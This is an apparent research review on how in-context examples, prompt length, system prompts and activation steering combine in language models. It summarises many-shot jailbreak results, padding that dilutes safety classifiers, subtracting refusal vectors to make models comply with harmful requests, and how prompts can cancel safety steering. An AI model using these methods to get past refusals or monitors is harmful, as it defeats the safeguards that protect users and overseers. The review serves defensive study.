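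A prompt with 256 examples is also very long, and length alone might weaken a model's refusals. To separate the two effects, Kim and colleagues filled prompts of the same length with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. The attack's success on Llama and Qwen models depended mainly on the prompt's length in tokens, not on the number of examples.

When they changed the content, harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in Llama models. Meaningless filler text also matched or beat harmful examples in those models. Success typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, a pattern that no power law with a positive exponent can produce.

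In the main experiments, each prompt also opened with an instruction that pushed the model to misbehave, so the results do not show that length alone defeats safety training. When Kim and colleagues used a harmless instruction instead, the attacks mostly failed, though they succeeded more often near the maximum length. The experiments may mostly show how filler affects a jailbreak that already works to some extent.

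The content of the examples mattered in other tests. Anil and colleagues gave Claude 2.0 examples from other topics, then asked it for help with deception. Examples about discrimination alone failed, while examples from a wide range of topics worked as well as examples about deception. Kim and colleagues found no advantage in using varied examples. They suggest that their examples, which came from public datasets, may have been less novel to the models. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B before its instruction training and found that harmful examples were more effective than harmless ones, as expected if the model learns from the examples.

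Lengthening a prompt without adding examples has inconsistent effects. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without the random text and about 40% with the most. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 40% or less, and GPT-5 nearly always refused at every length tested. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not mean that it did more harm.

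Padding also reduces the share of the prompt that is relevant. *LongGuard* (2026) separates the effect of this dilution from that of length in safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe. When harmless filler surrounded the unsafe content, the classifiers caught 76% of unsafe cases at 250 tokens and 25% at 32,000. When the unsafe content was repeated to fill the space, they caught about 85% and 68% at the same lengths. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution. Chat models may behave differently.

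A prompt with 128 examples differs from one with no examples in both evidence and length. Adding a third prompt, with neutral text of the same length as the examples, helps separate the effects of evidence and length.

### Newer models and added warnings

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measured the success rate of attacks with 32 to 256 examples on models from 2024 and 2025. The rate rose with the number of examples in Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256. It peaked much higher in two smaller open-weight models, at 63.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 39.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though the paper is inconsistent about how many examples produced these peaks. Adding examples still had an effect, but it differed so much between models that one model's results are a poor guide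 to another's.

Chen and colleagues also recorded the internal activations for a fixed harmful question as they added examples. As the number of examples rose from 1 to 16, the activations moved step by step from the region typical of harmful questions towards the region typical of harmless ones. They compare this to adding vectors, which would make examples resemble steering. However, they saw the movement in a two-dimensional projection, and their mathematical argument averages the effect over the examples, so the argument does not by itself explain why more examples should have a larger effect.

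Changing the prompt can defend against attacks that fine-tuning only delays. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences against a prompt with 205 examples that succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt lowered this to 54%. Adding written warnings before and after it lowered the rate to 2%, though they did not measure whether the warnings made the model less useful.

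Position may explain much of that gap. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that puts dozens of bad examples in the prompt. It succeeded 63.5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Adding one example of a refusal lowered the success rate to 58.0% when the refusal came at the start, 42.5% when it came in the middle of the bad examples and 4.2% when it came after the final question. The model still answered harmless questions almost as well as before. A law that depends only on the number of examples cannot explain this, because one example at the end had more effect than dozens of earlier ones.

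## Steering and in-context examples tested together

In their persona experiments, Bigelow and colleagues measured every combination of 33 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples, and they describe the results with one formula:

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The log-odds are for the answer that matches the behaviour shown in the examples, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. In this formula, steering contributes a·m and the examples contribute γN^(1−α), independently of each other.

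### Deriving the formula

Like the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues, the derivation starts from two hypotheses: that the conversation calls for a concept c, such as a psychopathic persona, and that it does not. In log-odds, Bayes' theorem is a sum:

log-odds given the prompt = log-odds before the prompt + log[P(prompt | c) / P(prompt | not c)]

In the formula, b is the prior, meaning the log-odds before the prompt. It is negative for behaviours the model rarely shows without examples. The last term is the evidence from the prompt.

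Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer in the prompt that conflicts with a hypothesis is equally strong evidence against it. All the answers in their prompts fit c, so the evidence for c would grow in proportion to N, as in the law that Arora and colleagues proposed. Because real models learn less from later examples, Bigelow and colleagues borrow the power law from research on many-shot jailbreaks and assume that the avoidable part of the NLL on the nth example is A·n^(−α). This sums to about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α) over N examples. They write the total as γN^(1−α) and use it in place of N.

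If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds, the next three together add another 1, and the next five together add 1 more. This slowdown comes from measured learning curves; Bayes' theorem does not require it.

The steering term assumes the *linear representation hypothesis*, that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, nearly perpendicular to the directions of other concepts. If so, a weighted sum of the activations, w·h plus a constant, gives the log-odds of c, and the weights w point along the concept's direction d. Steering replaces h with h + m·d, which adds m(w·d) to the log-odds. The factor w·d is the same for every prompt and is written as a in the formula. Because the shift does not depend on the prompt, it has the same form as a change in the prior, which is how Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering.

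The probability of the behaviour is then

p = σ(log-odds) = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds))

An intermediate equation in the paper has a minus sign in front of the log-odds, which would make the behaviour less likely with every example. The final model has the correct sign.

### The experiment

Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions, with each set built around one persona. The personas were a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, someone who believes there are no moral truths, and someone who believes life has no meaning. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half. They chose these personas because models rarely adopt them unprompted but could be expected to do so almost every time after at most 128 examples.

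Because the persona's answer is "Yes" on half of the questions and "No" on the rest, a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would produce the persona's answer more often on the first half and less often on the second. To have a consistent effect, steering must combine with the content of each statement in the model's later layers. A transformer's design doesn't guarantee that this combination shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt, so additivity, if it holds, is an empirical finding.

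Bigelow and colleagues used differences of means as steering vectors and applied them at the layer where a preliminary test had found the strongest effect (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). Steering strengths ranged from −10 to 10, with steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1, and the number of examples from 0 to 128. For each combination, they drew 100 random sets of examples, each followed by a random question, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer. For each model and persona, they fitted the four constants to 725 of these averages, which covered 29 of the 33 strengths.

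They tested the formula by cross-validation. They set aside the data for two or three neighbouring strengths, fitted the constants to the rest, predicted the data they had set aside, and repeated this until they had covered every strength.

| Test | Correlation of predicted and measured probabilities |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 |
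| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 |
| Traits that models show more readily | 0.87 |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 |

The larger Llama model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The traits in the fifth row included interests in science and music. Their correlation may be lower partly because behaviours that are common to begin with have less room to rise, which narrows the range of outcomes. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the errors are no larger. But the paper also reports that the curves for such traits sometimes rose more sharply or levelled off earlier.

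For the last row, the model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples in the prompt swapped the meanings of the three labels. The steering vector pointed from the normal labelling to the swapped one. The model needed many more examples to learn the swapped labels than to adopt a persona, but the formula still predicted the results well.

### How many examples it takes to outweigh steering

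At the crossover point N*, the log-odds are zero, so

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The table below uses the invented constants a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With these values, N* = (4 − m)².

| Steering strength | Crossover point | Rate with no examples | Rate with 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 9 | 4.7% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 16 | 1.8% | 98.2% |
| −1 | 25 | 0.7% | 95.3% |
| −2 | 36 | 0.2% | 88.1% |

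Without examples, a strength of −2 looks like a strong safeguard, since it makes the behaviour about seven times rarer. It divides the odds by the same factor after 64 examples, but by then the model shows the behaviour 88% of the time anyway. If steering shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount and the evidence keeps growing, suppression delays the crossover and cannot prevent it. (This does not apply to operations such as removing or capping a direction, which do not act as a fixed shift.)

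Stronger suppression delays the crossover longer. In this example, keeping it beyond 256 examples takes a strength of −12, and keeping it beyond 1,024 takes −28. But in Llama-3.1-8B, steering followed the formula only up to a strength of about 3 in either direction for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and up to about 1.5 for the other two personas. If the range in this example also ended at −3, steering could delay the crossover to 49 examples at most.

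Each step of suppression adds more examples to the crossover than the one before. The step from 0 to −1 adds 9, the next adds 11 and the one after adds 13. In the Bayesian law of Arora and colleagues, each tenfold cut in the prior odds adds about the same number of examples, but here the first tenfold cut moves the crossover from 16 examples to about 40, and a second moves it to about 74.

The diminishing returns also mean that the number of examples a steering vector is equivalent to depends on how many the prompt already holds. A strength of +1 has the same effect as adding 1 example to an empty prompt, 7 to a prompt with 9, or 21 to a prompt with 100.

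Bigelow and colleagues found that predicted and measured crossover points had correlations of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B. This is the more useful prediction for a developer because it indicates how long a prompt can get before it overrides a given amount of steering.

### What a correlation of 0.98 leaves open

The formula contains no interaction term, so fitting it cannot show whether there is an interaction. One way to test for one is to add a term that multiplies the two treatments:

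log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α) + δ·m·N^(1−α)

If δ is zero, steering shifts the log-odds equally at every prompt length. If δ is positive, steering has more effect as examples accumulate, and each example counts for less when steering suppresses the behaviour. If δ is negative, long prompts weaken steering. With the same invented constants as before, small values of δ move the crossover point considerably:

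| Steering strength | N* if δ = −0.1 | N* if δ = 0 | N* if δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| −1 | 21 | 25 | 31 |
| −2 | 25 | 36 | 56 |

A positive δ could overturn the conclusion that suppression only delays the behaviour. With δ = 0.1, examples have no effect at a steering strength of −10, so the model never adopts the persona, however long the prompt. The value of δ therefore matters a great deal in practice, provided that steering still works normally at such strengths.

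Such a difference barely lowers a correlation. With five strengths from −2 to 2 and seven prompts with 0, 1, 4, 16, 36, 64 and 128 examples, the 35 probabilities for δ = 0 and the 35 for δ = 0.1 correlate at 0.98, and the two sets of crossover points correlate at 0.99. Most of the variation in the probabilities comes from their rise from near 0% to near 100%, which both versions share. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so predictions of N* could all be a third too low and still correlate perfectly with the measurements.

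Cross-validation does not settle the question either. It guards against overfitting, which is a small risk when fitting four constants to 725 averages. Bigelow and colleagues held out a few neighbouring strengths at a time, so most predictions fell between strengths used in the fit, and every fit included prompts of all lengths. A stricter test would fit the formula with and without δ, compare the errors on held-out data, and report δ with its uncertainty. Holding out the longest prompts would also show whether the formula can extrapolate to them, and these are the prompts that worry developers most.

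Averaging over questions can also distort the measured effect of steering. Bigelow and colleagues say that their formula fits averages better than individual results, but an average need not behave like the cases behind it. Suppose half of the questions have log-odds of −3 and the other half +3, so that the average rate is 50%. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds of every question, the two rates become 27% and 99%. Their average is 63%, so the log-odds of the average rise only from 0 to 0.54. A mixture of easy and hard questions can therefore make steering look weaker than it is on any single question, and the size of the distortion changes as examples move questions towards the ceiling. Averages can also hide questions on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan and colleagues found such questions to be common in some datasets.

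The experiment shows that an additive rule in log-odds closely describes the average response over a wide range of prompts and moderate steering strengths. It rules out a large interaction in that range, such as steering losing all its effect on log-odds after a few examples, but a modest interaction is still possible.

### Where the formula stops working

At very large strengths, steering pushes answers towards an even split, so its effect depends on the number of in-context examples. After a few examples, extreme steering towards the persona raises the rate from near 0% to about 50%, but after 128 examples it lowers the rate from near 100% to about 50%. No change of scale can remove this interaction, because the direction of the effect reverses. Steering and examples are therefore additive only over a middle range of strengths, which differs between personas and has to be measured.

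Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. A transformer normalises its activations before it computes the final scores, so a huge vector added at every position outweighs everything else. They prove that the scores then approach a limit that depends only on the steering vector and the model's weights, not on the prompt. This would explain why even 128 examples lose their influence, though not why the answers split evenly. At moderate strengths their results agree better with the formula. The share of sampled text that another model judged to express the target concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the strength rose, apart from some cases in which punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

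Bigelow and colleagues also tested phi-4-mini-instruct, in which steering had no clear effect. They suggest that the model may represent the concepts non-linearly or not distinctly enough, or that their method may have produced poor vectors. They used only one method to construct vectors, and steering usually worked in only one or a few layers. The four models that the formula described well date from 2024. Three have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the fourth has 70 billion.

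One exploratory result raises doubts about the derivation, which assumes one direction for all prompts. Researchers normally compute a steering vector from single questions. Bigelow and colleagues also computed vectors for psychopathy from questions that came after up to 128 examples, apparently to match the prompts they would steer. After they scaled all the vectors to the same magnitude, those from longer prompts had a weaker effect than the one from single questions. The direction also changed abruptly as soon as the prompt contained one example. They have no explanation for this. If the direction that represents a persona changes with the context, the shift from a fixed vector may change too.

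### Smaller gains from steering in few-shot prompts

Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, combined steering with examples to generate training data, and their results look less additive. Four Gemma and Llama models wrote the texts in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese. The researchers trained a small classifier on these texts to recognise topics or sentiment, then tested it on human-written text. One kind of steering vector pointed towards the target language, and the other pointed from machine-translated text towards human-written text. The prompts contained either no examples or five.

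Steering improved the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100, by an average of 2.7 points when the prompt had no examples and 1.9 points when it had five. Cegin and colleagues call this a saturation effect. They think examples already make the output more like human writing, which leaves less for steering to do. The gain shrank most in the smaller models, from 2.9 to 1.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 2.0 in Gemma-2-9B. It stayed at 2.1 in Gemma-2-27B.

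A ceiling effect could also produce this pattern. The unsteered scores make it possible to check:

| Task | Prompt | Score without steering | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | No examples | 62 | 2.4 |
| Topic | Five examples | 70 | 1.5 |
| Sentiment | No examples | 74 | 3.0 |
| Sentiment | Five examples | 72 | 2.4 |

A ceiling on the score may partly explain why steering improved topic scores less when the prompt included examples. The examples raised the unsteered score by about 8 points and reduced the remaining room for improvement by about a fifth, but the gain from steering shrank by more than a third. A classifier of this size may also have a practical limit well below 100. A ceiling cannot explain the smaller gain for sentiment, because the examples slightly lowered the unsteered score and so left more room for improvement.

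This makes some overlap between the two treatments plausible, but the experiment was not a factorial test. Cegin and colleagues chose the best of four strengths separately for each combination of task, language, layer and prompt type, so the runs with and without examples often used different strengths. The outcome score also measures how much another model learned from the texts, not the steered model's own behaviour, so effects that are additive in that behaviour could easily be non-additive in the score.

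*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested prompts with up to 16 examples. A few examples produced most of the improvement when the target behaviour was broad, but when it was very specific, further examples helped less and sometimes made the results worse. The term γN^(1−α) can only rise with N, so it cannot describe this decline. The experiment also varied steering strength, but separately from the number of examples.

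### Whether steering changes the prior

In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, steering changes the model's starting point but not how much it learns from each example. Later studies have examined parts of this account.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the formula to a different task. They arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring, showed Llama-3.1-8B long random walks between neighbouring words, and had it predict a valid next word. Some prompts mixed stretches from both arrangements. As the ring's share of the prompt grew, the model needed a longer prompt to learn the grid.

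They compared two explanations of these curves. In one, the mixture changed only the prior. In the other, each arrangement also had its own rate of learning from evidence. The second fitted decisively better, even after a penalty for its three extra constants. This result concerns competing evidence, not steering, but it shows that a model in which only the prior changes can be too simple to describe how competing influences combine. If steering also changed the rate of learning, it would produce an interaction like the one that δ measures.

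Kowalyshyn and colleagues also steered the model by adding the average difference between grid and ring activations at the last position. This recovered about 45% of the difference in the model's preference between the two arrangements, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. They did not vary steering strength and prompt length in combination, so they did not test whether the two effects add.

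*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It distinguishes a model's prediction from the firmness of that prediction, meaning how much new evidence it takes to change it. The task was to predict tosses of a biased coin. An ideal observer who has seen 48 heads in 64 tosses gives heads a probability of 74%, which falls to 65% after 16 more tosses with only 4 heads. An observer who has seen 6 heads in 8 tosses starts with a similar prediction, 70%, but holds it much less firmly, and the same new tosses lower it to 42%.

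Li and colleagues found that a steering vector could make a model give the prediction that a record of coin tosses would support. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, 16 new tosses then undid the effect, but a neutral passage of the same length did not, so the new evidence was responsible rather than the extra text. The effect is unlikely to have disappeared because predictions reached 0% or 100%, since the new tosses were 25% or 75% heads and sensible predictions would stay far from those limits. In these two models, steering behaved like a prior based on very little evidence.

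This does not refute the additive formula. A change in the prior odds shifts the log-odds permanently when there are only two hypotheses, but a coin can have any bias, so even a genuine prior loses influence as tosses accumulate. A firm prior should still have influence after 16 tosses, though. The steering method also matters. Li and colleagues added the vector either once, at the last few positions of the record, or continuously, at every position. A vector added once can affect later predictions only through the key-value cache, and the model may easily override it when it reads new tosses. The steered prediction did persist through the new tosses in Qwen3.8-27B, where three-quarters of the layers replace attention with a running summary of the earlier text that may preserve the change.

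Their results also complicate the use of N as a measure of evidence. Across nine models, a written-out record of 64 tosses had the same weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, while a summary giving the number of heads and tails had the same weight as 9 to 151 new tosses. So the same information can be easy or hard for steering to outweigh, depending on how the prompt presents it.

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) moved from repeated examples to ordinary text and from two hypotheses to several concepts. After each sentence of a short story, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the story on six emotions, including happiness, sadness and fear. Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings for others. For example, steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. A formula with only one concept and its opposite can't represent these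 side effects, which were larger between emotions that the model treated as similar.

Whether a shift survived also depended on the type of vector. A difference-of-means vector worked when added at a single layer. Vectors from *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict the ratings from the activations, had little effect when added at one layer because the later layers corrected for them. They worked only when added across seven layers at once. The constant a in the formula therefore depends on the rest of the network as well as on the vector. For some vectors it is close to zero even though the direction accurately predicts the model's ratings.

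## Steering combined with system prompts and instructions

In the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues, the prompt influenced the model through examples. An instruction instead describes the desired behavior directly, and one sentence can change nearly every answer. Whether a steering vector adds to that effect depends partly on how the vector and the instruction each act inside the model.

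### A prompt as steering that varies from token to token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt as a form of steering and measure it. They take a reply that a model wrote under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and run the same text through the model with and without the instruction. At each token i of the reply they compute

Δᵢ = (hᵢ with the instruction) − (hᵢ without it)

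This difference is what the instruction adds to the residual stream at that token. If every Δᵢ had the same direction and length, the instruction would be equivalent to ordinary steering with a fixed vector. But the lengths varied widely. In Llama-3.2-3B, a sycophancy instruction strongly affected some tokens and hardly affected others, with the strongest effects at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn sycophantic or not.

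Heyman and Vandeputte therefore trained a form of steering with a variable strength:

h + α·ReLU(w·h + b)·z

Here z is the steering vector and α is the overall strength. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so the activation at each token determines how much steering that token gets. They learned w, b and z by making the steered activations match the prompted ones.

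They compared methods on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). Another model scored the replies from 0 to 100, and they adjusted each method until its replies were as coherent as prompted ones. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a constant difference-of-means vector at one layer scored 30. A constant vector trained to match the prompted activations scored 50, and a version with variable strength scored 75. When applied at all layers, the trained constant vector scored 91 and the variable-strength version scored 96, the same as the instruction itself. Variable strength therefore helps most when steering acts at a single layer. A constant vector at one layer moves the activations there further from the prompted ones than no steering does, though later layers partly correct this.

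The approach works less well for complex format instructions. Gemma 2 9B followed 72% of them with the best steering method, compared with 86% when given the written instruction. For several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the steered activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that a single direction cannot represent their effect. Some instructions also contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write, which a fixed vector cannot encode.

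If an instruction and a vector push along the same direction, their contributions at that layer add up to Δᵢ + m·d. But in the formula with ReLU, the instruction's contribution depends on the activation h, which steering at an earlier layer changes, so the two would interact. Suppose w·h + b is 1 at some token. Steering that raises it to 1.5 would increase the instruction's contribution by half, and steering that lowers it below zero would remove that contribution. Heyman and Vandeputte fitted the formula to unsteered activations, so whether it holds for steered ones is an open question.

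### What a refusal vector changes in attention

Steering could change the attention weights or the values that attention copies. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) tested which of these a refusal vector relies on in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding the vector makes these models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes them comply with harmful ones.

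For each new token, they ran the model without steering, saved its attention weights, and then used those weights in the steered model. This reduced steering performance by only 8.8% on average and by 15% in the worst case. Freezing the values that attention copies, instead of the attention weights, reduced it by 64%. Much of that loss comes from a term that, apart from a scaling factor, depends only on the steering vector and the model's weights. Removing this term alone reduced performance by 47%.

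This mostly supports additivity. If steering hardly changes attention patterns, the heads still copy information from the instruction at the same positions and in the same proportions, and the vector adds a nearly fixed term to what they copy. But removing the vector's direct input to the MLPs reduced the steering effect by 45%, and MLPs are nonlinear, so that part of the effect may depend on the prompt. The model also rescales its activations before each component, so a large vector reduces the instruction's share of the component's input.

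The effect of steering also depends on the positions where the vector is added. Cheng and colleagues added it at every position, including those in the prompt. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, the head then copies the vector at about full strength, however long the prompt is. If the vector is added only in the reply, a head that gives 90% of its attention to the prompt copies it at a tenth of that strength. Their experiments cover only refusal and one layer per model, so other behaviours may work differently.

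### How prompts move activations along a steering direction

Both accounts suggest checking whether an instruction moves activations along the direction used for steering. Researchers often do this with *persona vectors*, a method for character traits that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Heyman and Vandeputte describe the method as using five instructions that call for a trait, five that call for its opposite, and 20 questions to elicit replies. The vector is the difference between the mean activations under the two sets of instructions, so some overlap with the effect of a prompt is expected by construction.

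Researchers measure how far a model has moved along such a vector by taking the dot product of the vector with an activation. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages the activation over the reply and compares the result with another model's rating of the trait in the same reply. The two could correlate simply because both describe the same text. Measuring the activation before the model replies is a stronger test because it shows whether the measurement predicts behaviour.

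In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks. They used the choices to estimate how much each model favoured each task, then trained a linear probe to predict these estimates from the activation at the end of a task prompt. When they added instructions such as "you adore cheese", the probe's scores predicted the resulting shifts in choice on tasks about the instruction's subject, with a correlation of about 0.95.

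The same direction also works for steering. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As the strength rose from −0.06 to 0.06 of the typical activation size, the model's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random vector had no effect. Prompts and steering can therefore both change behaviour while moving activations along the same direction, but the correlation doesn't show that prompts work only through it.

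### When the instruction and the vector push the same way

An early test by Panickssery and colleagues makes it possible to calculate interactions. They combined three system prompts (none, one for the behaviour and one against it) with strengths of −1, 0 and 1 in Llama 2 13B Chat. Converting their average probabilities to log-odds gives these effects of adding the vector:

| Behaviour | No system prompt | Prompt for the behaviour |
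|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Corrigibility | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Hallucination | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| Preference for immediate reward | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Survival instinct | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Refusal | +0.5 | −0.5 |

For four of the seven behaviours, the effects are almost exactly additive in log-odds. The choice of scale matters. For corrigibility, the vector raised the probability by 26 percentage points without a system prompt (0.57 to 0.83) but by only 14 with one (0.79 to 0.93), although the shift in log-odds is the same. For hallucination and immediate reward, the prompt strengthened the vector's effect. For refusal, the vector raised the probability from 0.78 to 0.86 on its own but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.92 when the prompt already called for refusal. Changing the scale would not remove that reversal, but with only 50 test questions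 per behaviour, a three-point drop may be chance.

Later steering methods often help less when the prompt already contains an instruction. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed vectors from the difference between requests with and without a format instruction, such as to answer in lowercase. When the prompt left out the instruction, steering raised the share of replies in the right format from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt included it, the share was 60–90% before steering, and steering notably improved only two of four models.

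Their method of setting the strength makes a smaller gain likely. With u as the vector scaled to length one, they add c·u, where

c = (average component along u when the instruction is present) − (current component along u)

If the written instruction has already raised the component to its usual level, the steering strength c is close to zero. Steering therefore does little unless the instruction has had less effect than usual, whereas a constant vector adds the same amount each time. For length instructions, Stolfo and colleagues used a constant strength instead, and Phi-3 kept to the limit more often at every limit they tested, from one to five sentences.

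Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the format experiment with their own methods and reported all four conditions. The table shows the percentage of replies in the right format for one of their vectors, which has variable strength and acts at a single layer. The last two columns apply the standards of independent action and additive log-odds to their results.

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Vector | Both | Independent action | Additive log-odds |
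|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 72.5 | 62.8 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 97.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 66.8 | 54.9 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 95.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 85.7 | 66.1 | 93.1 | 94.5 | 98.9 |

The independent action model predicts every combined result to within 1.5 points, while the additive log-odds model overestimates them all. However, the good fit doesn't prove that the instruction and the vector work separately, because averaging over easy and hard kinds of instruction can also make the combined effect look smaller in log-odds.

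A weaker vector gave the opposite pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a constant vector for one layer, which alone barely changed the rate in Phi-3 Mini (11.9% without it, 11.6% with it). But when the prompt included the instruction, the vector raised the rate from 72.5% to 78.9%. In Gemma 2 2B, it had no effect alone and raised the rate from 66.8% to 74.2% with the instruction. This may be because the models always chose the most likely next token, so a weak push changed only replies that were already close to the right format, and the instruction made such replies more common. The interaction can therefore be positive for one vector and negative for another, even with the same models and instructions. Most combinations also made the replies less coherent than the instruction alone did.

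### When the instruction and the vector push opposite ways

The data from Panickssery and colleagues also cover conflicts. The next table again gives the effect of steering in log-odds:

| Behaviour | Adding, no prompt | Adding, prompt against | Subtracting, no prompt | Subtracting, prompt for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Corrigibility | +1.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
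| Hallucination | +1.1 | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Preference for immediate reward | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Survival instinct | +1.2 | +1.2 | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| Sycophancy | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Refusal | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

For six of the seven behaviours, subtracting the vector had a larger effect when a system prompt called for the behaviour. The clearest case is the preference for immediate reward. The prompt raised its probability from 0.49 to 0.81, and subtracting the vector brought it back to 0.48. If subtraction had shifted the log-odds by the same amount as it did without the prompt, the probability would have fallen only to about 0.78.

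Averaging over questions may explain part of this. If a prompt made the model less certain on many questions, the same shift in log-odds would change the average more. The published averages are not enough to tell whether this happened. The prompts were also ordinary instructions, whereas an attacker can write instructions designed to defeat suppression.

An instruction that seems to do little by itself can still remove most of the effect of steering. For corrigibility, a system prompt against the behavior lowered its probability only from 0.57 to 0.53. Adding the steering vector raised the probability to 0.83 without a system prompt, but only to 0.59 with that instruction.

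Tan and colleagues tested more behaviours in Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B, computing each vector on one kind of prompt and applying it to another. In two tests, they computed the vector on neutral prompts and applied it to prompts whose user message asked for the behaviour or its opposite. In the other two, they computed it on prompts whose system prompt called for the behaviour or its opposite, and applied it to prompts whose user message asked for the reverse. Behaviours that were easy to steer on neutral prompts were mostly easy to steer in these tests, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Rank correlations can be high even if steering is weaker overall, and on average it did have less effect than on neutral prompts, particularly in Qwen. Tan and colleagues measured this effect in log-odds, the scale on which the effects of steering and prompting seem most likely to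 add, so the weakening suggests that they don't simply add. In two of the tests, however, the vector had changed as well as the prompt.

The vectors also transferred less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed more between the two prompts. The correlations were weak (−0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen), but they suggest a practical problem, because developers usually want steering for situations where the model behaves unusually.

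Newer results with persona prompts show less weakening of steering. Gilg and colleagues tested their preference vector under six personas in Gemma-3-27B, and the probability of choosing the favoured task still rose from about 5% to 95% over the same range of strengths. It rose by at least 81 percentage points for every persona. Steering could also make the model choose a task that went against its persona. Because the probabilities start near 0% and end near 100%, moderate differences between personas could still exist in log-odds.

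Steering a model to favor one of two conflicting instructions is harder. Developers generally want system prompts to override user messages, and Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to strengthen this priority in Llama-3.1-8B. The model often ignored the system prompt when it conflicted with the user message, but usually followed an instruction that came with a claim of majority support. Zeng subtracted the average activation for system-user conflicts from the average for conflicts involving majority support, and added the result while the model answered a question about China's capital. Either the system prompt or the user message asked for fewer than five words, and the other asked for more than 30.

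As the steering strength increased, the answers became shorter, whichever role had asked for brevity. Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction-following in general, not obedience to the system prompt. But a vector that simply shortened answers would produce the same result, and at high strengths a random vector also shortened them in one of the two arrangements. Ruling out this explanation would require a case where the instructions conflict and steering makes the model follow the request for a longer answer.

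### When the question or the persona reverses the effect

A vector can also push in opposite directions on different questions. To explain this, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that vectors meant to favour correct, safe or unbiased answers mostly represent the probability the model already assigns to an answer. Models often favour correct answers, so a vector that strengthens the model's existing preference can look like a vector for correctness.

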